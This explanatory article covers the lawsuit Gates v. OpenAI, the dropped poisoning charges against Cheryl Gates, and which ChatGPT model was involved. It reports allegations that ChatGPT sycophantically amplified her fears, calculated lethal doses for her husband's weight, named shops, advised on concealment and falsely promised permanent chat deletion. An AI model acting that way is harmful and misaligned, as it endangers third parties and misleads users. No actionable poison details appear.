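# Gates v. OpenAI: the lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman plan to poison her husband

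## The lawsuit, the people and the dates

In *Gates v. OpenAI*, a civil lawsuit filed in November 2026, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, plan for months in 2025 to poison him and conceal it. Gates, who survived, works in cybersecurity and lives in Charlotte, North Carolina. He is suing OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that runs ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants damages and a court order that would change how the chatbot handles conversations about violence. In his complaint, he alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" an attempt on his life, as quoted in 102.5 The Lake's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), a radio station's digest of national news coverage.

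Police charged Cheryl Gates with attempted murder in October 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case six months later, citing insufficient evidence, and no court has convicted her of anything. The public accounts of her conduct come from her husband's complaint, police and court documents, and press reports about them.

### The parties and their lawyers

James and Cheryl Gates married in 2015 and separated in August 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs*, a local television report on the criminal case. By then they were in a custody dispute in which each accused the other of domestic violence. The dispute matters when reading the lawsuit because the complaint's account of Cheryl's fear of James comes from James, her opponent in family court. He portrays that fear as a delusion that ChatGPT fed, and he points out that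 he has no criminal record.

Cheryl Gates worked as a pediatric occupational therapist for Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools. Little of her side is on record. After her arrest, her attorney told a local station that he was still getting up to speed on the case and urged people to keep an open mind, according to CrimeOnline's *NC School Employee Charged With Poisoning Ex-Husband* (2025). When the civil suit became public a year later, a lawyer for her did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. News reports name only OpenAI and Altman as defendants. If they are the only defendants, she does not have to answer the complaint and has no formal occasion to dispute it, though either side could seek her testimony.

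"OpenAI" is several companies. A nonprofit foundation, once called OpenAI, Inc., oversees a business that sells access to OpenAI's models. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint in a separate case, names the foundation, the operating company (OpenAI Group PBC), a holding company and Altman. The short title *Gates v. OpenAI Inc.* uses the foundation's old name. James Gates accuses Altman personally of putting profit ahead of safety and loosening safeguards that could have blocked the replies his wife received.

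Two law firms filed the suit: Tech Justice Law and Norman, Judkins & Couch. The first, the Tech Justice Law Project, describes itself as a "women-led strategic litigation and advocacy organization" and helped bring the first lawsuits against Character AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Three weeks before the Gates suit became public, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three other cases against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Meetali Jain, who represents James Gates, also signed the Lines complaint. A ruling in any of the firm's cases against OpenAI could help or hurt the others.

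### The filing and what it asks for

James Gates filed the lawsuit in the Superior Court of California for San Francisco County, in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters. The case number is CGC-26-641965. Daily Pioneer and the Hindustan Times article *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) both date the filing to Thursday 5 November 2026.

凤凰网's *美国男子起诉OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a report by the technology publication Ars Technica, gives a different chronology. It places the filing about a week before a grand jury indicted Cheryl Gates in October of an unspecified year, and says the suit became public only in the first week of November. This sequence fits neither possible year. Police arrested her in October 2025, but the "26" in the case number marks a suit from 2026, just as the "25" marks the year in *Lacey v. OpenAI*, CGC-25-630808, one of the Superior Court of California's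 *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). An indictment in October 2026 does not fit either, since prosecutors had dropped the charges in April 2026 and 102.5 The Lake reported none pending that November. The summary probably misreports the Ars Technica article. The best-supported filing date is 5 November, although the case number would also allow a date some days earlier, which only the court's docket could rule out.

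Hindustan Times counts nine causes of action, or separate legal grounds on which James Gates says he should win. They are probably similar to those in the Lines complaint, most of which allege that ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI designed badly or sold without adequate warnings.

The suit seeks four things, according to 凤凰网, including compensatory and punitive damages. Compensatory damages would pay James Gates for his losses, which 102.5 The Lake describes as physical, emotional and financial. Punitive damages would punish OpenAI. No report gives a sum, because California law forbids a plaintiff in a personal injury case to state one in the complaint. To win punitive damages, Gates must meet a higher standard of proof, showing malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Because OpenAI is a corporation, he must also trace the misconduct to an officer, a director or a managing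 agent. The accusations against Altman may therefore help the claim against the company, even if the claim against Altman himself fails.

The third demand is for an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to detect and interrupt conversations in which a user appears to be planning violence against an identifiable person. James Gates's lawyers had been thinking about orders of this kind for some time. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a report published that May, covers remedies in litigation over social media and AI chatbots, and four of its eight authors work at Tech Justice Law.

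The last is "algorithmic disgorgement", or model deletion, which is an order that a company destroy a model or algorithm because of wrongdoing in how it was made. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, created the remedy in 2019. The agency ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated in it. Legal scholars disagree about how well the remedy applies to other cases. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) likens its principle to that of a product recall, but argues that the remedy often falls short of this in practice because many separate parties build and control an AI system and data moves among them in complicated ways.

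Deletion is also an awkward remedy for the Gates case. Cambridge Analytica's algorithms came from data it should never have had, whereas James Gates's grievance, as reported, is about a model's replies. Nothing in the coverage suggests that OpenAI took his data to build the model. Before ordering deletion, a court would have to decide what OpenAI should delete, and the model at the center of the suit is no longer in ChatGPT.

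### Timeline

The main events run over about two years. Those before the arrests are allegations, apart from the separation.

- Around late 2024: Cheryl Gates returns to paid work. Her husband suggests that she use ChatGPT to make reusable templates for her reports, and she is soon using it daily, for household questions as well as work. 凤凰网 takes this account from the complaint and places her return to work about two years before the suit.
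- Late 2024 to September 2025: she uses ChatGPT to research toxic substances, according to court documents described by We Got This Covered, an entertainment website.
- June to September 2025: she tries several times to poison her husband, according to the complaint. He falls severely ill in July. The couple separate in August.
- September 2025: James Gates finds a handwritten note that lists substances and includes reminders to clear conversations and log out of ChatGPT. He goes to the police.
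- 7 October 2025: police arrest Cheryl Gates on charges of stalking and damage to property, then release her, as CBS News reported.
- 10 October 2025: police arrest her again. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025) adds two charges to the earlier pair: attempted murder, and contaminating food or drink to incapacitate someone.
- April 2026: prosecutors drop the attempted murder and contamination charges.
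- 5 November 2026: James Gates sues OpenAI and Altman.

Sources give different dates for the alleged poisonings. WSOC-TV, citing court documents, gives 8 July 2025. Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink* gives two dates from the husband's allegations, 12 July and 18 August. The complaint gives a wider range than either. A difference of four days can matter in a case about a chatbot's influence, because a reply from ChatGPT on 10 July might have contributed to a poisoning on 12 July but not to one on 8 July.

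The early dates are also uncertain. James Gates describes his wife's use of ChatGPT as moving gradually from work templates to marital complaints to poison. If she started using it in late 2024 and was already researching toxic substances before the year ended, the change was quick, and it is harder to say that months of conversation produced her interest. But neither date is firm enough to support that argument. Time-stamped chat logs would settle the timing, and police obtained her logs during their investigation.

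### GPT-4o

In the suit, James Gates blames a particular model, GPT-4o, which Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls "retired". A model is the trained system that generates replies in the ChatGPT application, and OpenAI changes it from time to time. The company released GPT-4o in May 2024 and soon made it the default, so most people who used ChatGPT over the following year were using GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it as the default with GPT-5. Many users objected because they preferred the older model's warm manner, and within days the company let paying subscribers switch back. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about nine months before Gates sued.

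Most of the conversations at issue would have run on GPT-4o, but it is unclear which model was used in the last weeks of the alleged plot. By 18 August 2025, the later of Court TV's two dates, a user would have been talking to GPT-5 unless they had deliberately gone back to the old model. OpenAI also revised GPT-4o several times without renaming it, so even the earlier conversations may not all have come from the same version. For a design-defect claim, James Gates will need to link the important replies to the version that produced them, and OpenAI is better placed than he is to know which version that was.

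### What a complaint is, and where the case stands

A complaint sets out the facts a plaintiff says he can prove, the legal grounds for his claims, and what he wants the court to order. Its statements are allegations until the defendant admits them or the plaintiff proves them. The Gates complaint includes screenshots of conversations, which are more credible than assertions alone because OpenAI can check them against its own records and would quickly expose a false one. But a plaintiff's lawyers choose which screenshots to attach, and a handful of replies from months of use cannot show how typical they were or how often ChatGPT refused.

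A defendant in California normally has 30 days from formal delivery of the complaint to respond. It can file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations, or a demurrer, which argues that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge assumes those facts are true when ruling on a demurrer, so a win for James Gates at that stage would mean only that his allegations, if true, support a legal claim, though headlines may well suggest that the court has accepted his story. He would have to prove the facts later, after both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. For most claims, a civil plaintiff has to show only that his version is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial, which is why the end of the prosecution did not prevent the lawsuit.

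The case has just begun. 102.5 The Lake described it as pending on 6 November 2026, and OpenAI's response would not have been due until early December even if the company had received the papers on the day of filing. So far OpenAI has responded through the press, saying that it banned the user and gave information to law enforcement.

The suit may be grouped with similar cases against OpenAI. In February 2026 the San Francisco court issued an order in a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. The order covered five cases against OpenAI, four from Los Angeles and one from San Francisco. A later suit joins such a group only if the judge in charge adds it. James Gates would then not have to argue alone over questions common to all the cases, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product, but he could also have to wait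 on lawsuits whose facts differ from his.

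## The police evidence and why the criminal charges were dropped

The prosecution of Cheryl Gates began in October 2025 and ended in April 2026 without a trial. Police had collected a good deal of evidence that she had researched and planned a poisoning, but much less evidence that she had put a drug in her husband's drink. Both felony charges depended on proving that she had.

### Two arrests and four charges

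Cheryl Gates was first arrested on 7 October 2025, for two misdemeanors. Police alleged that she had put a tracking device on her husband's vehicle and broken his window, according to CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink*. The next day a detective gave sworn information to a magistrate, a judicial officer who decides whether there are grounds for an arrest, and the magistrate signed a warrant for two felonies. The police department's domestic violence unit arrested her again on 10 October.

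The North Carolina General Court of Justice's *Warrant for Arrest* (2025) lists charges of attempted first-degree murder and contaminating food or drink. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's press release shortened the first charge to "attempted murder". The magistrate who signed the warrant found "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that she had committed the crimes, which is a much lower standard than the proof required at trial. Court TV reported that a judge denied her bond on 13 October, and Fox News (2025) reported that her employer suspended her with pay.

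In the first of two felony counts, the state accused her of trying to kill James Gates "with malice aforethought". In the second, it accused her of putting prescription medications in his energy drink to cause "a black out condition or incapacitation". Someone could intend both, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and wanting a person to pass out doesn't establish that intent. The warrant's only description of the alleged act therefore supports the second, lesser charge better than the first.

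To prove the lesser charge, prosecutors would have needed to identify the drug. The North Carolina offense covers contamination with a controlled substance, a drug that the law restricts because people may abuse it, and many prescription medicines are not controlled. In October 2025 it was still unclear what the drug was, according to both Law&Crime's *School therapist tried poisoning her ex after placing 'tracking device'* and The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*.

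### The evidence

According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, James Gates says he found a handwritten note with reminders about ChatGPT at the top of the page. He says in his complaint that the note listed substances, some marked "lethal", and dosage plans below the reminders.

If Cheryl Gates wrote the note, it is probably the strongest evidence of what she intended. It connects lethal substances with ChatGPT on a single page and suggests that she wanted to hide her conversations. But no report mentions a date on the note, a named victim or a handwriting comparison. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT that her husband might poison her, and she believed that he was spying on her. Those fears might well lead her to clear her chats even if she wasn't planning to hurt anyone, though they don't explain the dosage plans as easily.

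Most of the public information about the other evidence comes from an affidavit, a sworn statement by a police officer. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) quotes the most from it. According to the affidavit, investigators used email, ChatGPT, Meta messages and Apple records to find that the woman had researched and bought what she needed and had "attempted to carry out her plan". The research covered drug combinations and several plant poisons, including oleander.

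Account records are good evidence of research and purchases because companies timestamp them and users cannot easily alter the company's copy. Prosecutors would still have had to show that she was the person typing. Nothing on record suggests that anyone else used her account, though a defense lawyer would have asked who knew the password.

The larger problem is that the officer's phrase about attempting to carry out the plan is a conclusion. A search history and a receipt cannot show what happened to a can of energy drink unless the user wrote about it afterwards, and she does not do so in any of the quoted passages. The plant research also fits poorly with the warrant, in which the alleged contaminant is prescription medication. Research into several poisons may show that she was determined to find one that would work, but it does not show which, if any, she used.

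The affidavit also lists syringes, medical droppers, scales, a capsule-filling kit and medications from Cheryl Gates's workspace at home. With the note and the searches, these items suggest that she had moved from asking questions to gathering equipment. But each item also has ordinary uses. People fill capsules with vitamins, and a pediatric therapist might have droppers or syringes for unrelated reasons. If a laboratory had found the same drug on a syringe and in a leftover drink, that would have settled much of the argument, but no report mentions such a finding.

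It is unclear who collected the items. 102.5 The Lake describes police searches of the couple's home and digital records. In the affidavit, as NTD quotes it, the officer wrote only that the items were "collected and turned in as evidence", which could mean that police found them in a search or that James Gates delivered them. At trial, a defense lawyer could more easily challenge evidence that had passed through the accuser's hands.

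The affidavit relies on James Gates for evidence of the poisonings themselves. The officer wrote that Gates had provided evidence of his incapacitation, and of a foreign controlled substance in his drink, on 12 July and 18 August. That description would fit a video of him in a confused state and residue from the drink, but it could equally cover photographs, a home drug test or his own account.

A video could show that James Gates was ill and roughly when, but not why. Residue could show the cause if a laboratory identified the drug and prosecutors could document the chain of custody, which accounts for the sample from the day he took it until the test. If he kept the drink himself for weeks while preparing to fight his wife in family court, the defense could have suggested that he added the drug. There is no evidence that he did, but prosecutors would have had to answer the suggestion, and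 reliable records of the sample would have been their best answer.

Police also alleged that Cheryl Gates put a tracking device on her husband's vehicle on 28 September 2025, according to WSOC-TV. The stalking warrant, as Law&Crime quotes it, accuses her of harassing him "on more than one occasion" in this way. If true, the allegation shows that she was watching him after they separated. It is weak evidence that she planned to poison him, because a spouse may track the other to gather material for a custody case, or out of jealousy or fear. A judge might have excluded it from a trial on the poisoning charges, since American courts generally bar prosecutors from using one bad act to prove that a person has the character to commit another.

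### Conflicting dates and a possible indictment

The earlier conflict over the dates of the alleged poisonings comes partly from the police documents. The warrant gives 8 July 2025 as the date of the offense, while the affidavit says James Gates was incapacitated on 12 July and 18 August. The affidavit also gives 8 July as the first day of the ChatGPT research. The most likely explanation is that the detective used the start of the period under investigation as the offense date, and news outlets then repeated it as the day of the poisoning. The warrant charges her with acts "on or about" 8 July, which allows some latitude.

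James Gates's accounts are difficult to match to any one day. In October 2025 he told a reporter that the drink had tasted funny, so he took a sip "and that was it", according to WSOC-TV's *Documents reveal CMS employee’s alleged plot to kill ex-husband*. In the complaint, he describes heart symptoms, severe weakness, abdominal pain and being too confused to write a coherent text message. He may have been describing different occasions, as he also reported months of odd-tasting drinks and frequent illness. North Carolina courts do not usually require prosecutors to prove the exact date of a crime, but a jury would have wanted to know which drink made him ill and how much of it he drank.

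It is also unclear where the couple were living. Fox News reported that they lived apart at the time of the incident, but WSOC-TV dates their separation to August, and James Gates says he became ill in July after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. Fox News may have applied the couple's October living arrangements to the summer. The discrepancy probably matters little for the July incident, but it could matter a great deal for 18 August, because if the couple had already separated, prosecutors would have had to explain how she reached his drink.

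The ChatGPT research is reported to have begun in either late 2024 or July 2025, and the later date is much better supported. We Got This Covered gives the earlier date, but NTD, Court TV and Fox News all describe research between July and September 2025, and NTD takes its dates of 8 July to 29 September directly from the affidavit. The July date may mark only the start of the records that police relied on, so it does not rule out earlier questions. But it removes most of the reason to think that Cheryl Gates was asking about poison within weeks of first using ChatGPT.

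The police report number begins with 20250901, which looks like the date 1 September 2025. If James Gates first went to the police then, the alleged research continued for four weeks after they opened a file, and the tracking device appeared in the same period.

The 凤凰网 summary also mentions an October indictment but doesn't give the year. An indictment in October 2025, soon after the arrests, would be consistent with everything else in the record. Indictments come from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether a felony charge should go forward. It hears only the prosecution's witnesses and, like a magistrate, decides whether there is probable cause. Prosecutors in North Carolina can dismiss a case after an indictment, and sometimes do when the evidence turns out to be weaker than it first appeared.

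It is also possible that no grand jury indicted her and the "indictment" in the summary was really the arrest warrant. Either way, the reference gives no reason to doubt the April 2026 dismissal.

### The custody dispute and Cheryl Gates's side

James Gates applied for custody of the couple's children on 8 October 2025, according to NTD. That was the day after his wife's first arrest and the same day the magistrate signed the felony warrant. A father who believed his wife had tried to kill him would have had good reason to act quickly. Her lawyers could also use the timing to question his motives, since criminal charges against one parent can help the other in family court.

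The public reports do not describe the domestic violence claims that the spouses made against each other, or say whether a court accepted any of them. In a criminal trial, prosecutors could have argued that the marriage gave the wife a motive, while the defense could have used her claims to argue that she was researching poison because she was afraid. The complaint gives some support to that defense, although James Gates argues in it that her fear was a delusion.

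Elyse Hamilton-Childers, who coordinates Mecklenburg County's domestic violence fatality review team, found the allegation unusual. She told WSOC-TV that the team had reviewed no case since 2018 in which poisoning was the cause of death, and that in most of the cases it had seen, a pattern of abuse came before the killing. She was not involved in the Gates investigation, and her figures cover only deaths, so they don't measure how often people try to poison a partner and fail.

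Cheryl Gates has not publicly given her account. The court appointed a public defender for her, according to The Independent, and the only statement on record on her behalf is a lawyer's request in October 2025 that people keep an open mind. Her silence is almost no evidence of whether the allegations are true, because defense lawyers routinely tell clients facing a felony charge to stay silent, and prosecutors dropped the case before she had to present a defense.

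### What prosecutors would have had to prove

In North Carolina, a person is guilty of attempting a crime if they intend to commit it and take a step towards it, called an overt act, that goes beyond mere preparation but falls short of completing the crime. In *State v. Price* (1971), the state's supreme court required the act to go far enough towards the intended result to be "the commencement of the consummation". For attempted first-degree murder, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to kill, acted with malice, premeditation and deliberation, and committed an overt act to carry out that intent.

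The requirement exists because people think about crimes, and even plan them, without going through with them. The line between preparation and attempt is a matter of judgment. Many other American jurisdictions ask whether the defendant took a "substantial step" that strongly confirms a criminal purpose, a test that gathering special equipment can sometimes meet. North Carolina's older wording is generally less favorable to a prosecutor who can prove little beyond planning.

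Most of the evidence against Cheryl Gates shows only preparation. Asking about poisons, writing a list, buying supplies and keeping them in a workspace may show what she meant to do, but she could have done all of this and then changed her mind. Putting a drug in her husband's drink and leaving it for him would clearly have been an overt act, and it would also have been the central fact in the contamination charge. Prosecutors therefore could not prove either felony without proving that she had done this.

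According to 102.5 The Lake, the charges were dropped because prosecutors could not prove an "overt act", and investigators pointed to a lack of preserved physical evidence and medical documentation. The station's article is a digest of other outlets' reporting and the only source for these details. Daily Pioneer, which cites state court filings, reports only that they were dropped for insufficient evidence, and the district attorney's office declined to comment. The station's more detailed explanation is still plausible because it matches the gaps in the affidavit.

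Police did have physical evidence, including the syringes and droppers, but they apparently lacked a preserved sample that could show what James Gates drank. This seems to conflict with the affidavit, which refers to a controlled substance in his drink. The public record does not resolve the conflict. Perhaps he had a photograph or a home test result but no longer had the liquid, or perhaps a sample existed but prosecutors did not think they could rely on it in court.

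The missing sample mattered more because there were no medical records. James Gates did not go to hospital or seek other treatment, according to the affidavit. A doctor's notes from July could have recorded his symptoms independently, and a blood test might have found a drug. Without them, the prosecution had his word that he was ill and his belief about the cause. An ordinary illness or the caffeine in energy drinks could also have caused his symptoms. If he first went to the police on 1 September, two weeks had passed since the later of the two incidents in the affidavit, and investigators had probably lost the best chance to test him.

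A jury can convict on circumstantial evidence alone, so the dismissal does not mean that the case was hopeless. A prosecutor could have made a serious argument that a woman who researched poison, wrote down doses and gathered equipment, and whose husband then became violently ill, had very probably poisoned him. But all twelve jurors would have had to accept this beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defense could have replied that the illness might have been a coincidence and that she might never have carried out the plan. Without a test result, prosecutors understandably decided that they would probably lose.

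No report explains how the two misdemeanor charges, over the tracking device and the broken window, ended. Neither depended on proof of poison, but 102.5 The Lake reported in November 2026 that no charges of any kind were pending.

### Why the lawsuit can go on

The charges against Cheryl Gates were dismissed before a trial began, so no judge or jury decided whether she was guilty. The constitutional rule against trying a person twice for the same crime therefore does not protect her from new charges, and North Carolina sets no time limit on prosecuting felonies. Prosecutors could reopen the case if better evidence appeared, including evidence from the lawsuit against OpenAI. Because she could still be prosecuted, she can refuse to answer questions if called to testify in that suit when the answers might incriminate her.

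Even an acquittal would not have stopped James Gates from suing. The state must prove a criminal charge beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. This lower standard is called the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities. In California, a civil verdict needs only nine of twelve jurors. In a well-known example of the difference, a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths in 1997.

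The lawsuit also involves different defendants and legal questions. Prosecutors had to prove that Cheryl Gates committed a crime, whereas James Gates is trying to prove that OpenAI and Sam Altman are responsible for harm he suffered. The overt act requirement applies to criminal attempt, not to product liability or negligence. The chat logs are also more useful to him than they were to the state. In the criminal case they were mainly evidence of her intent, but in the civil case ChatGPT's replies are themselves the conduct he complains of.

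If a jury thought it 70 percent likely that Cheryl Gates had drugged her husband's drink, that would be too little to convict her, but under the lower standard James Gates would win on that point. He still has to prove that someone poisoned him and that ChatGPT's answers contributed to it. OpenAI's lawyers can point to the missing blood test and the other gaps in the evidence that Cheryl Gates's lawyers would have used.

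## What ChatGPT is alleged to have said

Almost everything the public knows about Cheryl Gates's conversations with ChatGPT comes from news reports that summarize and quote her husband's complaint. James Gates says he learned what the conversations contained after police obtained the logs. He alleges that his wife used ChatGPT for paperwork, came to confide in it about the marriage, and then received a plan from it to kill him and get away with it. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* quotes the complaint as calling this a "personalized plan." No report gives dates for individual chats, so the order of events here follows the complaint, and some stages may have overlapped.

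### Work, the household and the marriage

She first asked ChatGPT for report templates, and nobody alleges that the answers did harm. A careful assistant would have written the templates and perhaps warned her not to paste in her patients' confidential details.

She was soon also asking about family schedules, gardening and the medicines in the house, according to 凤凰网. Such questions can be answered safely, for example by explaining what a medicine is for or which plants to keep away from a pet. But the later questions about poison also involved medicines and garden plants. A question about a toxic shrub would not have looked unusual in her account, so the warning sign would have been a change in what she wanted to know about it.

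Money became tighter, the couple began to discuss divorce, and she took her complaints about her husband to ChatGPT. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier", as Daily Pioneer quotes the complaint, feeding her beliefs that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. He also alleges that it described him as controlling, abusive and intimidating, and suggested that a psychiatric disorder made him dangerous, though he says he has no record of one.

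According to 凤凰网, he accuses ChatGPT both of magnifying fears she already had and of inventing new reasons to be afraid of him. The second accusation is more serious, because it would mean some of the fear began with the chatbot. It could be checked fairly easily against the full logs, for example by seeing whether she or ChatGPT first called him abusive. None of the exchanges quoted in news reports shows a new fear starting with ChatGPT.

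Some of her worries also had a basis in real events. The couple were talking about divorce, and many people in that position worry about money without being deluded. However, James Gates says he had not consulted a divorce lawyer, which is some evidence that he wasn't planning to leave her with nothing.

A safe answer at this stage would have taken her distress seriously without judging her husband on her account alone. It could have asked what she had seen him do, and suggested a counselor, a family lawyer or, if she felt unsafe, a domestic violence hotline. Telling her that she was imagining things would have been a mistake. WSOC-TV reported that each spouse later accused the other of domestic violence, and a chatbot with only one spouse's account cannot tell who is right. A model might simply take the user's side because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and validate the person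 using it.

### Questions about poison as self-protection

Cheryl Gates's first reported questions about poison were about a toxic garden plant. She asked whether it was poisonous and said her husband might feed it to her without her noticing, according to Daily Pioneer's account of the complaint. James Gates treats this explanation as a cover for her real purpose. But she may have been sincere, at least at first, if she believed her husband was a threat.

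ChatGPT could have answered safely, whether or not she was sincere, by giving only information that a potential victim can use. A person who fears poisoning needs to know the symptoms, when to call an ambulance or a poison control center, how a doctor can test for a toxin, and how to report the suspicion to police. That information would have been of little use to her if she was planning to poison someone. A potential victim doesn't need to know how to prepare the poison or give it to someone, or the precise lethal amount, since anyone who swallows any of it should get help at once.

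According to 凤凰网's summary, ChatGPT went well beyond that and explained preparation, amounts and administration. When she asked whether the plant would show up in an autopsy, it replied, according to Daily Pioneer, "This is a critical question — and you're asking it for exactly the right reason."

In context, "the right reason" probably meant her stated fear of being poisoned herself, though read alone the line looks like praise for a murderer's caution. Someone afraid of being poisoned might want to know whether investigators would discover the cause if she died. The reply is still bad, because ChatGPT endorsed her motive with complete confidence and had no means of checking it. And if she really was in danger, advice on staying alive would have been much more useful than information about her own autopsy.

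### Questions about her husband

She kept asking about poisoning in at least 25 separate conversations, according to 凤凰网, and at some point the questions were clearly about James. In one, she asked how much of a substance would kill almost immediately, "for me or him" (translated back from Chinese). In another, she asked whether a particular amount of a drug would kill a man of roughly her husband's size.

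James Gates alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly calculated lethal amounts of the medicines in the house for someone of about his weight. According to 102.5 The Lake, it also named shops in Charlotte where his wife could buy dangerous substances anonymously. These details are the basis for calling the plan "personalized". Reference books contain much of the general information about drug toxicity, but they don't apply it to a particular man and the medicines in his house. If the screenshots confirm the allegations, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that ChatGPT merely repeated public facts.

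The words "for me or him" should also have raised concern about suicide, since a person who asks what would kill her quickly may be considering it. None of the reports mentions that ChatGPT asked her about this. A safe response would have been to refuse to give any amount, ask directly whether she was thinking of hurting herself or him, and give her a crisis line and an emergency number. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT did not refer her to police, a therapist or poison control, but a referral might appear in a conversation that his lawyers left out.

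### Concealment and the promise of deletion

The complaint says that in the last stage she asked how to hide a poison and avoid being caught, and ChatGPT gave her practical suggestions. The title of one conversation explicitly referred to drugging a drink in secret. ChatGPT normally writes these titles from the first messages in a chat, although users can change them. If ChatGPT wrote this one, it accurately labeled a covert poisoning and continued the conversation anyway.

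No answer to the request would have been safe at this point, so ChatGPT should have refused completely, without offering a milder alternative or discussing which ideas would fail. It should also have urged her to call emergency services if anyone might already have swallowed something. According to the complaint, she was trying to poison her husband between June and September, so that advice could have mattered.

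James Gates also alleges that ChatGPT assured his wife that she could permanently delete her chats and clear away other digital evidence. He calls this a plainly false account of how ChatGPT handles data, according to 凤凰网. He is very probably right about the chats. Under OpenAI's usual policy, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately, and the company erases its own copy within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. But in May 2025, a federal judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, and OpenAI's duty to keep new deletions lasted until 26 September, so an unqualified promise of permanent deletion was false for nearly all of the period that police described.

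The accuracy of ChatGPT's reply depends on its exact wording, which the reports do not quote. Telling her that deleted chats disappear from her history would have been true, but telling her that nobody can ever recover them would have been false. Police obtained logs, but that doesn't show whether the reply was accurate, because no report says whether she had deleted any chats or whether the logs came from her devices or from OpenAI.

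It is unclear how much the falsehood helps James Gates's case. If his wife believed the assurance, she may have been less afraid of getting caught, and the reminder in the handwritten note to clear conversations suggests that she at least meant to delete them. But bad advice about destroying evidence also makes the evidence more likely to survive. His better argument is that ChatGPT should not have helped at all. It can safely explain the deletion policy and its exceptions to someone who asks for the sake of privacy, but once that user has asked how to get away with a poisoning, the safe answer is a refusal, even if the information would be accurate.

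### When the purpose became plain

James Gates alleges that ChatGPT kept the conversations going after his wife's questions had become "obviously suspicious", in 凤凰网's translation. The summary does not link that phrase to a particular message. The clearest turning point it describes came when she began asking about James himself, after presenting her research as self-protection.

The point can reasonably be put earlier, when she asked how to prepare and give the poison. Her questions then stopped fitting her stated reason, because a potential victim has no use for that information. A careful listener, such as a pharmacist, would have become uneasy then, before she asked about anyone's weight.

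OpenAI could argue for a later point. She does not say that she intends to kill her husband in any of the messages quoted in news reports, and even "for me or him" leaves some doubt about whom she had in mind. She also spread the questions over many conversations. ChatGPT's ability to use details from earlier chats depended on its memory feature, which users can turn off, and no report describes her settings. Without memory, the model might have received a question without the earlier ones that make it look alarming.

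This defense weakens once the questions turn to a man's body weight, and it fails for any conversation openly about drugging someone's drink, because a model did not need to remember anything to recognize that request. Instructions for poisoning a person are unsafe whatever the user's purpose, so ChatGPT should have withheld them even while her motive was unclear. The exact moment her motive became clear matters more for deciding when OpenAI should have suspended the account or alerted someone.

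### Missing logs and the change of model

The police affidavit, as The Independent reported it, supports the claim that she asked ChatGPT about poisons. James Gates is suing over ChatGPT's replies, but the published parts of the affidavit do not describe them, so the public has only the excerpts his lawyers chose.

The full logs are not public. They might show that ChatGPT refused many times and that she kept rephrasing until it answered, which would help OpenAI portray her as a determined user evading its safeguards. They might also show worse replies than the ones in the complaint. The messages before each screenshot also matter, because a model's reply depends on the whole conversation. If she had told ChatGPT that she was writing a novel, for instance, the same replies could look like help with fiction, though nothing in the reports suggests that she did.

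The Gates excerpts nevertheless deal directly with the alleged plan, unlike the public chats in some similar cases. Fortune (2025) reported that the public chats in a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in 2025, contain no specific discussion of either killing.

It is also uncertain which model wrote the replies, because GPT-5 became the default partway through the summer. The affidavit, as NTD quotes it, describes drug research over 84 days, 54 of which fell on or after the date of the change. The conversations about concealment, which the complaint places last, are the most likely to have used GPT-5. Subscribers could go back to GPT-4o, but free users could not, and no report says which kind of account she had.

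A single conversation might contain replies from both models, because OpenAI moved existing chats to GPT-5 when it made the change. GPT-5 read the earlier exchange before continuing it, so in a long conversation that began in July, GPT-4o's validation of her fears could have influenced GPT-5's answers in August.

*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, from Bloomberg Law, reports that in another case, brought by a family over a fatal overdose, OpenAI said the chats "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". The Tech Justice Law Project represents that family too. Retiring a model may reduce the need for a court order about future conversations, but it does not answer a claim for harm the model did while it was in use. If GPT-5 wrote some of the worst replies to Cheryl Gates, James Gates would have to broaden his case beyond GPT-4o. He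 would also have a stronger reason to ask for changes to ChatGPT as a whole, since the problem would have persisted in a later model.

This uncertainty should be fairly easy to clear up. When a user exports their ChatGPT account, the file normally labels each reply with the name of the model that wrote it. If police obtained the logs in that form, they may already have the answer, although the label would not show which revision of GPT-4o was running that day.

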